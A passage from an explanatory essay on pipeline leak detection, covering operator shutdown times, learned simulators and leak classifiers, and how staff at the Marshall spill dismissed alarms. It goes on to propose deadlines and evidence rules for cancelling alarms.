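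Operators' responses also varied widely. Among the 68 releases for which the study lists a shutdown time, operators shut the pipeline down within 15 minutes in 32 cases, in 15 to 40 minutes in 27, and in 1 to 44.5 hours in 8. Shaw and colleagues write that in several of the larger releases, procedures may have allowed controllers to ignore alarms, restart pumps or open a valve, which increased the spill. They list false alarms among the main problems the technology still has to solve.

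### Networks in place of the model or the alarm

*Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins* (2026) replaces a sewer's hydraulic model with a learned simulator but keeps the mass balance. Each pipe's score is the square root of the product of the mass-balance residuals at the manholes on either side, after scaling for the size of the flows. Scaled residuals of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, but 0.4 and 0 give a score of 0. A bad reading at one end is therefore less likely to make an intact pipe look leaky.

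The program then estimates the leaked volume by adding up the difference in flow between the two ends over time. It leaves out the change in the water stored in the pipe, which it cannot calculate accurately during a leak. Over a long enough period, this omission has little effect on the estimate, for the same reason that the 2-hour alarm finds smaller leaks than the 5-minute one, but waiting that long delays the result.

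Other researchers replace the alarm logic with a classifier trained on examples of leaks. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on physical leaks in a laboratory. Air and water flowed through a six-metre pipe with two small holes that could be opened, and two sensors recorded the pressure. The classifier used no mass balance and had to decide from five seconds of readings whether there was no leak, one leak or two.

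An earlier study on the same apparatus had reported 100 percent accuracy. Suleiman and colleagues reached 93.3 percent with a similar test, in which the classifier had been trained on other data from every combination of air and water speed. They then tested it on each combination after training it only on the other 14. Accuracy fell to 59.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The classifier raised false alarms in 34.1 percent of the leak-free samples and missed 10.2 percent of the leaky ones.

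A neural network had the lowest rates of both false alarms (16.4 percent) and missed leaks (8.0 percent). At one decision every five seconds, it would still raise about two false alarms a minute, far more than a control room could investigate.

An operator could reduce the false alarms by recording normal flow at every speed the pipeline uses, but could hardly create leaks at every speed to train on. Each recording covers only 30 seconds of steady flow, so the results don't cover starting and stopping, the conditions that misled the staff at Marshall. A mass balance does not need examples of leaks, but its stored-oil term has to be right.

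### Who may cancel an alarm, and by when

The operators at Marshall had the authority to stop the line and the analyst had the expertise to interpret the alarm, but the analyst's opinion in effect cancelled the alarm, and nobody had to show that the pipe was intact. A safer rule for any residual alarm is that the operator on duty stops the process or switches to the fallback at the deadline unless someone has produced evidence against the fault. An expert can supply that evidence, but doubt about the software is not enough.

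The deadline should depend on how much damage each minute does. At 396,000 gallons an hour, ten minutes of pumping adds 66,000 gallons. If the staff had kept to the ten-minute rule during the first restart and left the line shut, they would have pumped in about a tenth as much oil. The time limit also has to carry over through a restart or a shift change. At Marshall, the staff reset it with each new attempt and kept their earlier explanation.

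Staff should cancel an alarm because of a harmless explanation only if that explanation predicts something they can check before the deadline, preferably with a reading independent of the alarm. If the cause is column separation, the pressure should rise once the gap has filled. If an alarm clears because the flow has stopped, staff should still treat it as open until someone has tested the pipe another way. Shaw and colleagues similarly recommend using at least two detection methods based on separate physical principles.

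After the accident, Enbridge barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, added flow meters to Line 6B and doubled the number of emergency simulator sessions. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. That stops them from proposing causes and solutions, but it doesn't cover cases like Marshall, where the software could not be used to determine whether the alarm was valid. Operators should treat such an alarm as valid, just as a plasma controller should treat an infinite threshold as an alarm.

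Operators will have similar excuses for dismissing alarms on learned simulators, such as a high residual floor, a faulty sensor or a sudden change in operating conditions. In a fast controller, where the fallback has to be automatic, engineers will build these excuses into the software as conditions that suppress the alarm. Each condition needs a time limit and confirmation from an independent measurement, or the software will repeat the mistake made at Marshall with no one there to question it.
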